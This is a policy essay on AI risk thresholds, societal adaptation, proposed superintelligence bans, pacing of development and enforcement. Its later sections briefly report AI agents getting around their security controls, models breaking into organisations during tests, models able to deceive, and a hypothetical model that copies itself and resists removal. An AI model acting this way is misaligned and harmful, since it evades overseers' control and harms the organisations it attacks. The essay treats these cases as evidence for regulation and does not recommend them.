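A capability threshold concerns what an AI system can do. For example, a company might refuse to release any model that can give a biology student working instructions for a weapon. Developers can test for this before release. But Koessler and colleagues call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Capabilities are an even weaker proxy for social change. A test can show that a model can do a bookkeeper's work, but whether bookkeepers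 become poor depends on employers, customers and the benefits system.

Some regulators use an even cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and it places extra duties on their developers. Developers can calculate the amount of computation before training, but Koessler and colleagues recommend it only as a filter for choosing which models to examine.

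A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a limit directly concerns the harm people care about, and it lets regulators compare different threats, such as a cyberattack and a biological weapon, for instance by expected deaths. But someone has to estimate the risk, which is hard for an event like an AI-enabled coup because there are no past cases to learn from, whereas airlines have decades of flights.

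Outcome thresholds, such as Anthropic's unemployment tiers, require no forecast, but they trigger a response only after people have begun to suffer harm. That delay may be acceptable for job losses, which a government can partly make up for. They would be useless against a coup, because the officials who were supposed to respond would already have lost power. Outcome thresholds therefore suit harms that build up slowly and leave institutions working.

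A red line is a threshold that must not be crossed, whatever the expected benefits. Most thresholds are milder, and crossing one may only require a company to run more tests or inform a regulator.

### How a safety regulator does it

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how it decides which risks to allow. It divides them into three regions:

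- Unacceptable risks are ruled out whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.
- Tolerable risks may continue if the people responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable.
- Broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action.

For a member of the public, the unacceptable region starts at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the broadly acceptable region lies below 1 in a million. In 2025, HSE was moving the framework to its website and said it did not intend to change the principles.

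This framework combines two positions often treated as rivals in debates about outright avoidance. It sets an upper limit on risk that benefits normally cannot override, and it lets people weigh benefits against drawbacks below that limit. Because the limit is above zero risk, it avoids forbidding nearly everything.

HSE has a separate rule for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. A site exactly at this limit for 50 years would have about a 1% chance of such an accident.

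The figure came from a political decision. Parliament had discussed reports on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers judged the risk there only just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its rule on that judgement. It describes its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major hazard sites, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction for purely societal risks. A published figure may therefore have less force than it seems to.

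If someone extends the rule in strict proportion, ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. Only the first row below is HSE's, and the rest is arithmetic:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable chance per year |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion |

In every row, the number of deaths multiplied by the chance is 0.01 per year. No developer could show that an AI system meets the limit in the last row. Lowering the tolerable chance in strict proportion to the number of deaths is also a choice. Many people dread one accident that kills 500 more than ten accidents that kill 50 each. If the tolerable chance fell with the square of the number of deaths instead, the limit for 500 deaths would be 1 in 500,000 per year.

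Social harms are hard to place on such a scale. HSE doubts that its rule even applies to a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, and it says there are no agreed weights for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's. It would be harder still to say how many deaths are as bad as the end of free elections. It can also be hard to estimate how often social harms occur. Inspectors can count explosions, but people can lose political influence over decades without any single event to count.

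The harm may also grow faster than the size of the disruption. If a government takes over one of a country's ten newspapers, the other nine can report it. Taking over all ten does much more than ten times as much harm, because no independent newspaper is left to expose the government's other abuses.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests using scenarios when numerical thresholds don't work. Officials define the highest tier as the full harmful outcome and lower tiers as partial versions of it. For the loss of a free press, a low tier might be government control of three newspapers, and a higher one might be courts no longer protecting the rest. Each tier can then have its own response. This avoids false precision, but a real decline may not match the scenarios.

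### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, have tried to write thresholds for social harms as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* defines intolerable risks as risks of severe harm, including physical danger, violations of people's rights, greater inequality, financial losses and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm can come from deliberate misuse, a malfunction or a chain of smaller failures.

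This definition is broader than the working test of extremity because it doesn't require the harm to persist or to weaken corrective capacity. It is also unclear whose values determine what counts as "unwelcome". For example, many people in 1970 would have considered IVF's later effects on the family unwelcome.

Raman and colleagues want policies that prevent intolerable harm. Because good evidence is scarce, they recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. This is sensible for irreparable harms, since a government that waits for reliable estimates has no threshold in the meantime, but it also means accepting more false alarms.

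They also recommend a margin of safety, which means setting thresholds well before the harm becomes severe. For models that anyone can download and modify, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert. Some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can often get around them.

Uncertain test results need a margin too. Suppose the limit is a 10% improvement in how well novices perform a dangerous task, and testers find a 7% improvement, with a plausible range from 2% to 12%. Because the top of that range is above the limit, even though the average is below it, Raman and colleagues would ask for more testing with a larger sample.

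Their threshold for socioeconomic disruption, unlike the others, also depends on how society manages the technology. It covers AI systems that can displace a substantial number of jobs "without adequate mitigations", such as distributed ownership or a basic income, leaving large groups poor and without means to subsist. The same accounting agent could therefore be intolerable in a country without income support but tolerable in one that has it.

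That fits the earlier conclusion that a government can prevent mass poverty without preventing automation. It also makes the threshold hard for a developer to apply, because testing a model can't show what parliament will do about benefits. A country could cross the threshold by cutting a benefit, without any change in its AI systems. It is also unclear why a threshold for jobs should rely on a basic income that a later government may abolish, if a threshold for weapons should ignore safeguards that may fail.

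The wording is also too vague to apply automatically. Raman and colleagues say that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict, but two evaluators could easily disagree about what counts as a "substantial" number of jobs. Raman and colleagues present the thresholds as a starting point, which governments and companies should supplement with explicit tolerances and estimates of likelihood.

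Discrimination can be measured by the ratio between two groups' rates of good outcomes. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates a minor disparity. If a bank's AI system approves 60% of applications from one group and 42% from another, the ratio is 0.7, which is outside that range. Auditors can calculate this from existing records, without predicting how society will respond.

### GovAI's case for risk thresholds

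Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they focus on the harm itself and measure risk in a common unit, which helps companies spend their safety budgets consistently. Risk thresholds also leave companies free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes a particular safeguard may soon be out of date.

The main objection to limits on estimated risk is that estimates of AI risk are very unreliable. Such limits also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is too much, work out which capabilities would raise risk above that level, and base most of their decisions on those capabilities.

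Suppose a government will tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that terrorists use a certain AI model to carry out a deadly attack. Suppose also that analysts expect ten groups a year to ask the model for help, and estimate that a group with working instructions would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If the model always gave working instructions, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100, which is ten times the limit. The developer may therefore release the model only if it gives working instructions in no more than one test in ten.

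Testers can check that last figure, but it depends heavily on the guesses behind it. For example, if 100 groups a year would ask for help, the limit should be one test in a hundred. This reliance on guesses is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For a social outcome, analysts would have to guess even more, including how many firms would buy an AI agent and how many displaced workers would find other jobs.

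Other experts share some of these doubts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. The scale ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. These were some of the average scores:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
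| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should pause development if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Training computation alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
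| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts supported a pause after a model crosses a red line but had no clear view on a strict rule for risk estimates, mainly because they considered the estimates unreliable. The survey defined red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of mitigation. Under that definition, the Berkeley threshold for lost jobs is not a red line.

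Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they are. The answers also predate the AI security incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### A warning sign for a slow change

A threshold for lasting mass unemployment needs an indicator, a level, a duration, someone to measure it and an action. The following version is invented, and it is designed to catch a collapse in wages as well as a loss of jobs:

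| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of people aged 25–54 who earn enough from work to cover basic living costs |
| Measured by | The national statistics office, from payroll records |
| Warning | The share stays 2 percentage points below its earlier average for six months |
| Response to the warning | The office studies the causes, and the government prepares income support |
| Threshold | The share stays 5 points below its earlier average for two years |
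| Response to the threshold | Income support starts automatically, and large employers must pause further automation in the worst-hit occupations for a year |

A 5-point fall is far from extreme, which leaves a margin of safety, but the response could still come late. If the share falls by 1.5 points a year, it reaches the 5-point threshold after three years and four months, and the government has to act two years after that. By then the share has fallen by 8 points, or 8 million people in a country with 100 million people of that age. The warning would come less than two years into the decline. A separate indicator for people in their early twenties might move even earlier, since the ADP payroll data show the shortfall among young workers first.

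A shorter wait would bring more false alarms. After the 2008 financial crisis, the share of Americans aged 25–54 with a job fell by almost 5 percentage points and stayed near its low for about two years. AI played no part in that drop, but a slightly lower threshold would have triggered a pause in automation.

People could also game the indicator. A measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), and the experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues largely agreed that this applies to AI thresholds. A government that wanted to avoid paying income support could lower its official estimate of living costs. Firms that expected a pause could hurry to automate before it began, which would make the fall worse. A law could set the formula for living costs and require an outside audit. The statistics office could also publish labour's share of national income, so that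 a government would have to distort two figures.

Disputes about causes are harder to deal with. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to remote work, and a pause in automation would do little about a fall caused by remote work. Income support helps people whatever the cause, so it can start automatically. For the pause, the law could give an independent panel six months to decide whether AI is a major cause, and specify what happens if the panel can't agree. A temporary pause seems the better default because it gives firms a reason to hand over data that might clear them, whereas they would benefit from prolonging the dispute if no pause followed. It would sometimes stop harmless automation, however.

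This kind of indicator would work badly for lost political influence, because people might lose the means to respond before the figures changed. Officials could measure corrective capacity instead. For example, a tax office could work without its AI agents for one week each year while auditors recorded how much of the normal work its staff completed. If staff completed less than half in two successive years, the office would have to train more people before automating anything else. Such a drill can reveal dependence before it does any harm, though a manager could inflate the result by choosing a quiet week.

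### Who should set the line

AI companies know their systems best, but they profit from a lenient threshold while other people bear most of the harm. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where governments commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet the standard. As of late 2024, AI companies mostly defined acceptable risk themselves. The survey by Schuett and colleagues suggests that people's interests affect their opinions here. Participants from the private sector agreed less than the others (an average of 0.5 compared with 1.33) that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold.

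Experts can estimate a risk, but someone must still decide whether to accept it. According to Behrens and Özcan, the French limit on the yearly chance of reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. The physics of reactors is the same in both countries, so the difference must come at least partly from how much risk each government is willing to accept.

Legislatures have a better claim to make that choice, because voters can replace their members. Koessler and colleagues similarly regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. In the Canvey Island case, a useful precedent, specialists assessed the danger and elected politicians decided whether to tolerate it. Because legislatures are slow and AI tests may need revising every few months, a parliament could decide which harm is intolerable and let a regulator update the tests.

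Citizens could help decide which losses are intolerable. Some participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask a citizens' panel how to test a model for hidden abilities, but it applies less to asking how many years without a livelihood are too many. The panel would still need accurate information, and HSE gave a similar reason for publishing its first account of tolerable nuclear risks in 1988.

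Concentrated power is a special case because the government itself may be the danger. A legislature that the ruling party controls has the same conflict of interest over automated police that a company has over its own products. Thresholds for concentrated power should probably require a large majority to change and independent courts to enforce them. Otherwise, a leader who wants more automated police could raise the limit on them with an ordinary vote.

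## Preventing, slowing or adapting in practice

A threshold achieves little unless the response attached to it works. Prevention, pacing and adaptation make different demands on governments and break down in different ways:

| Response | What it requires | What people give up | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A definition that courts can apply, a way to catch violators, and enough countries taking part | The benefits of the forbidden systems, and some freedom from inspection | Somebody builds the system secretly or abroad, or the law catches the wrong systems |
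| Pacing | Rivals who also slow down, and a plan for the extra time | Earlier benefits and some sales | The time passes and nothing is safer |
| Adaptation | Institutions that notice harm and respond to it | Money for defences and spare capacity | The harm outruns the response or disables the institutions |

A country can combine all three, so the practical question is how much to rely on each.

### Adapting to what AI can do

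Adaptation starts from the assumption that an AI capability exists and will spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace harm through five stages. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on AI systems act on development and spread, while adaptation acts on the three later stages. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to its files:

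- "Avoidance" makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details.
- "Defence" stops the use from succeeding. The company can train its staff to spot such emails and limit who may open sensitive files.
- "Remedy" limits the damage after the criminal gets in. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer can't rely on what he steals.

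"Avoidance" in this sense is much weaker than avoiding an outcome outright, because the criminal still has the AI system.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions, which they expect to become less effective over time, mainly because training costs are falling. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in six years, and regulators would have to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful. If they restricted only the most capable systems of the day, which few developers can afford, a capability forbidden this year would be legal for everyone a few years later.

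Safeguards built into models can also fail. Some developers leave them out, and small teams with a copy of a model can often remove them cheaply. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did online a week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. Restrictions also affect legitimate users, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a terrorist but also to a student or a vaccine researcher.

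In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that anybody can give policymakers reliable probabilities of catastrophe. They therefore favour resilience, meaning measures that help society deal with surprises, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger cyber defences. These would be worth having however AI develops. Drastic interventions, especially attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, could make society less resilient by leaving everybody dependent on the same few models.

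AI models have improved faster since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in AI research. This leaves less time to prepare for each new capability, though it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mostly about how slowly organisations change their habits.

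Adaptation and resilience both work poorly against an outcome that destroys the capacity to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. This cycle requires functioning ministries, courts and researchers. They concede that fast progress could outrun it, and that some harms might become permanent if left unchecked even briefly. One of their remedies for losing control to AI decision-makers is for government agencies to remove harmful systems from critical roles, much as competition authorities act against companies. An agency can do this only while it has power over the systems, and it would lose that power in a coup.

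Adaptation is more promising when people start before it looks necessary, because it can then help prevent an extreme outcome. For example, a tax office that keeps enough trained staff to work without its AI agents makes gradual disempowerment less likely, as does a court that can disable automated police.

### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025, a coalition of AI scientists, Nobel laureates, faith leaders and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by the British peer Lord Hunt, the coalition wants the ban to stay until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably.

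A ban with conditions like these is less strict than a red line, because it would end once there was enough evidence and support. The scientific condition clearly isn't met. In a letter to the prime minister, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It is less clear how scientists could meet this condition. If they can learn to control superintelligence only by studying systems close to it, a strict ban could prevent the research that would justify lifting the ban. The call also doesn't specify who would declare that a consensus exists.

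Legislators in two countries turned the idea into bills in September 2026. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one on 8 September. ControlAI, the campaign group that wrote it, has published a draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to overpower, bypass or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intending to produce benefits would be no defence.

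The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, covers AI that surpasses people in most cognitive fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A second part, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. Reckless violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

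Both definitions describe what a finished system could do, so testing whether a system meets them would require building it first. The bills therefore also restrict "precursors", abilities that suggest superintelligence is getting closer. In ControlAI's draft, these include breaking into computer systems and manipulating people without meaningful human direction. The draft also prohibits all work on automating AI research. The American bill bans any system with at least one of six listed traits, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

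Reason objects that this would outlaw AI already in use, since the sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The objection is accurate, but it may not trouble the sponsors, who want to halt advanced development anyway. A ban that waited for the finished product would come too late. As with harms that add up, officials have to forbid steps that are not extreme in themselves. The precursor rules will therefore produce many false alarms, for example by catching a company that trains a model to find security flaws in order to repair them.

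ControlAI's list of authorities also leaves out Parliament and the courts. The prohibition does bind the Crown, but the draft is better suited to an AI system that escapes everyone's control than to a prime minister who uses obedient AI systems against judges.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government declined, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes it as open to narrower measures. The second reading was set for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely pass without government backing, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted little further progress. On 30 November Burnham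 called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI, to be settled during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, including the ability to step in when AI goes wrong and checks by independent experts, but does not include a ban.

The American bills were still in committee in the autumn. Sanders intends to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November. President Trump could still veto a ban, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

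### Banning particular uses

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is narrower. Since February 2025 it has prohibited certain practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work, with some exceptions. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, similarly called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and for a moratorium on other high-risk ones until safeguards existed.

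Bans on uses are easier to apply. A court can find out whether an employer ran emotion-recognition software, and the employer loses little by giving it up. But such a ban does not stop a system from escaping during training, before anyone has used it. It may also fail to cover seizures of power, since the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

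Anthropic has been lobbying for something in between. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, describes a bill that would let a federal judge block a model's release if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and only the Commerce Department could bring a case. The judge would rule on evidence about one particular model, so the bill should cause fewer false alarms than a list of precursors. But it would not cover mass unemployment or a slow loss of political influence, and it relies on a department whose head the president can fire at will.

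### Slowing down

Employees of AI companies called for pacing in an open letter in July 2026, and Amodei's first essay on the subject followed in September. Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democracies would then agree to limit the speed of progress. They would need government help to do this, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks that spending one or two extra years on making models safer could greatly reduce the risk. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly.

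In November, Dario Amodei added principles for legislation. One is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help build its successor, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

A hypothetical example shows how much such waits might slow development. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each generation of models, and the full wait is added to that time. In two years it would build about six generations with no wait, about five and a half with a 14-day wait, and about three and a half with a 90-day wait.

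The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a moderate slowdown is enough. He argues that Amodei has to assume careful work and moderate caution will reduce the risk to an acceptable level, an assumption Amodei asserts without defending. If controlling superintelligence requires a discovery that nobody makes in the extra years, slowing down only postpones the danger. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this leaves the judgement to a company that would lose most of its business by stopping.

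Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new start dates of its delayed training run. The blog accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would have legal consequences. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts if they were free to publish what they saw.

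Trump's opposition is a larger obstacle. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His administration has also ruled out mandatory licences for new models. He doesn't reject every precaution, since according to Amodei a voluntary White House accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. But companies can't safely agree to limit the pace of AI development if the government may treat the agreement as a cartel, and a company that slows down alone may lose its customers.

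### Cheating and rival states

A ban or a speed limit works only if people can detect violations. Training the most capable models now takes large data centres with specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. ControlAI's draft builds on this and would require designated suppliers of computing power to record who uses it, how much they use and for what purpose. An inspector who finds a data centre may still struggle to tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Falling costs will also make smaller violations possible. Verification therefore seems feasible for some years but not indefinitely, and a ban would probably have to tighten as training got cheaper.

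Critics of the American bill worry that companies abroad would continue work that the bill made illegal in the United States. Amodei likewise cites the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as a reason not to stop. Hunt replies that a race is also dangerous for those in the lead, because they could lose control of their own military systems, which no country wants.

Hunt's reply supports an agreement better than it supports stopping alone. Suppose a government is sure that it can build superintelligence before its rival. It gains 100 if it does so and keeps control, and loses 300 if it stands aside and the rival builds a system and keeps control. If the builder loses control, everyone loses 1,000, and the chance of this is 20% whoever builds it. The expected values are:

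- Race: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120
- Stand aside while the rival builds it: 0.8 × (−300) − 0.2 × 1,000 = −440
- Agree that neither builds it: 0

Racing is terrible here, but it is still better than standing aside unless disaster is certain. The agreement is better than racing once the chance of losing control exceeds about 9%. Warnings about superintelligence could therefore lead both governments to want a treaty even though neither is willing to stop first.

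The numbers leave out the possibility that a rival that no longer felt rushed might take more care, which would make stopping alone less bad. They also leave out cheating. An agreement is worth 0 only if the rival keeps it, and a government that complies while its rival cheats successfully is back at −440. This is why verification matters so much, and why the American bill's call for international agreements may be harder to achieve than the domestic ban.

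### Lost benefits and the power to enforce

Sanders himself acknowledges AI's value in science and healthcare. A ban limited to superintelligence could still allow specialised medical systems, but the American pause would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning any covered system. Read literally, the pause could prevent a company from fixing a fault in a model that hospitals already use. An exception for repairs would be easy to write, but it would give companies a reason to describe improvements as repairs.

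Enforcement powers could also be abused. The proposed American department could inspect models, refuse to authorise them, and order dangerous systems taken offline or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A government with these powers could use them against a critic's company, or keep the best systems for itself. More generally, limiting who can build dangerous systems reduces the risk that somebody eventually will, but it gives the few who still can an advantage over everyone else. Bernardi and colleagues count the distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of openly released models.

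A licensing scheme makes this tension worse than a complete ban does, because it creates a small group of permitted builders. Under a ban that also binds the state, nobody can legally have the forbidden system, but the state still has its inspectors, and citizens would find it hard to discover a secret government project. ControlAI's draft offers some protection by allowing officials to use the information they collect about computing only to enforce the law, and by requiring ministers to review the evidence for their precautions at least every six months. Also giving courts and opposition parties a right to inspect the state's own data centres would be safer still.

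### Three earlier bans

Hunt argues that countries have reached agreements on contentious subjects before. The bans on human reproductive cloning, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals suggest when such agreements are likely to work.

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed human cloning. The UN's 2005 declaration against it isn't binding, and the United States has no federal law against it, yet there is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby. People gave up very little by forgoing cloning, because few parents wanted a clone, IVF was available to most of those who wanted a child, and Britain and some other countries kept related medical research legal. A determined scientist can still defy a similar consensus. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China, and a court later sent him to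 prison.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty may still have discouraged other countries from developing such weapons, but the Soviet case shows how much a state can hide when the forbidden work looks like ordinary research.

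The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been much more successful. Its members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Manufacturers had substitutes or could develop them, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

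AI shares some of the features of these cases that make a ban most difficult. Like biological research, AI research uses the same equipment for peaceful and dangerous purposes. Atmospheric instruments cannot detect an illegal training run. Cloning had few customers, whereas investors value AI companies on the expectation of more capable systems, and armies want those systems too. A finished model is also much easier to copy than a refrigerator factory.

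Two points favour a ban. Very few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, so governments can apply controls more easily than they could with germs. Specialised AI systems might also give people most of what they want from superintelligence, much as substitute chemicals replaced those that damaged the ozone layer. That would make a ban far easier to agree on, but if a general system turned out to be much more useful, companies and governments would be under constant pressure to break the ban.

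### Using accidents to win a ban

Some supporters of prevention hope that smaller accidents will provide the political support that forecasts have not. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. People rarely accept expensive precautions against a disaster that they have never seen.
2. A small AI accident shows them that the danger is real.
3. Public attention fades quickly, so campaigners should have a ban ready and push for it at once.
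4. A ban won in this way could prevent a much larger disaster.

In his call for action on superintelligence, Sobel writes of "an early warning shot" and says there may not be many more. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), his bill followed several incidents in which AI agents got around their security controls, including the one at Hugging Face.

History gives the argument some support. In the United States, Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had stalled until news came that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a stronger law in 1962. But the law's best-known new requirement was that manufacturers prove their drugs effective, whereas the problem with thalidomide was safety. An accident can help pass a reform that has little to do with the accident's cause, and that reform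 may be good or bad.

Accidents often bring less change than campaigners hope. *After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, found that such "focusing events" can push an issue up the political agenda without leading to new policy. They can also lead to a different policy from the one campaigners want. In November 2026, a cyberattack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack, ordered reviews of the government's cyber defences and promised tougher security rules. These measures were a reasonable way to adapt to that attack, but they did not bring a ban on superintelligence any closer.

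An accident may also be weak evidence for the danger campaigners fear. According to Mondaq, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and the details it released suggest that the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. That is a reason to improve testing arrangements, but only indirectly a reason to expect machines to seize power. If campaigners present every fault as a step towards extinction, people may stop listening before a more serious warning comes. Accidents also draw attention to sudden harms, so a policy based on them would tend to neglect the slow loss of human influence, which may never produce a dramatic event.

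A company that expects each incident report to be used as an argument for closing it down will report as little as it can. Aviation partly avoids this by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. AI regulators could do the same for near misses while still requiring companies to disclose serious harm publicly.

Campaigners could avoid some of these problems by stating before an accident what would count as evidence for their case. A parliament might decide in advance that if a model copies itself outside its developer's control and resists removal for a week, developers must stop training more capable models for six months while investigators report. A faulty test setup would not trigger the pause, and legislators would not have to write the rules right after a disaster.
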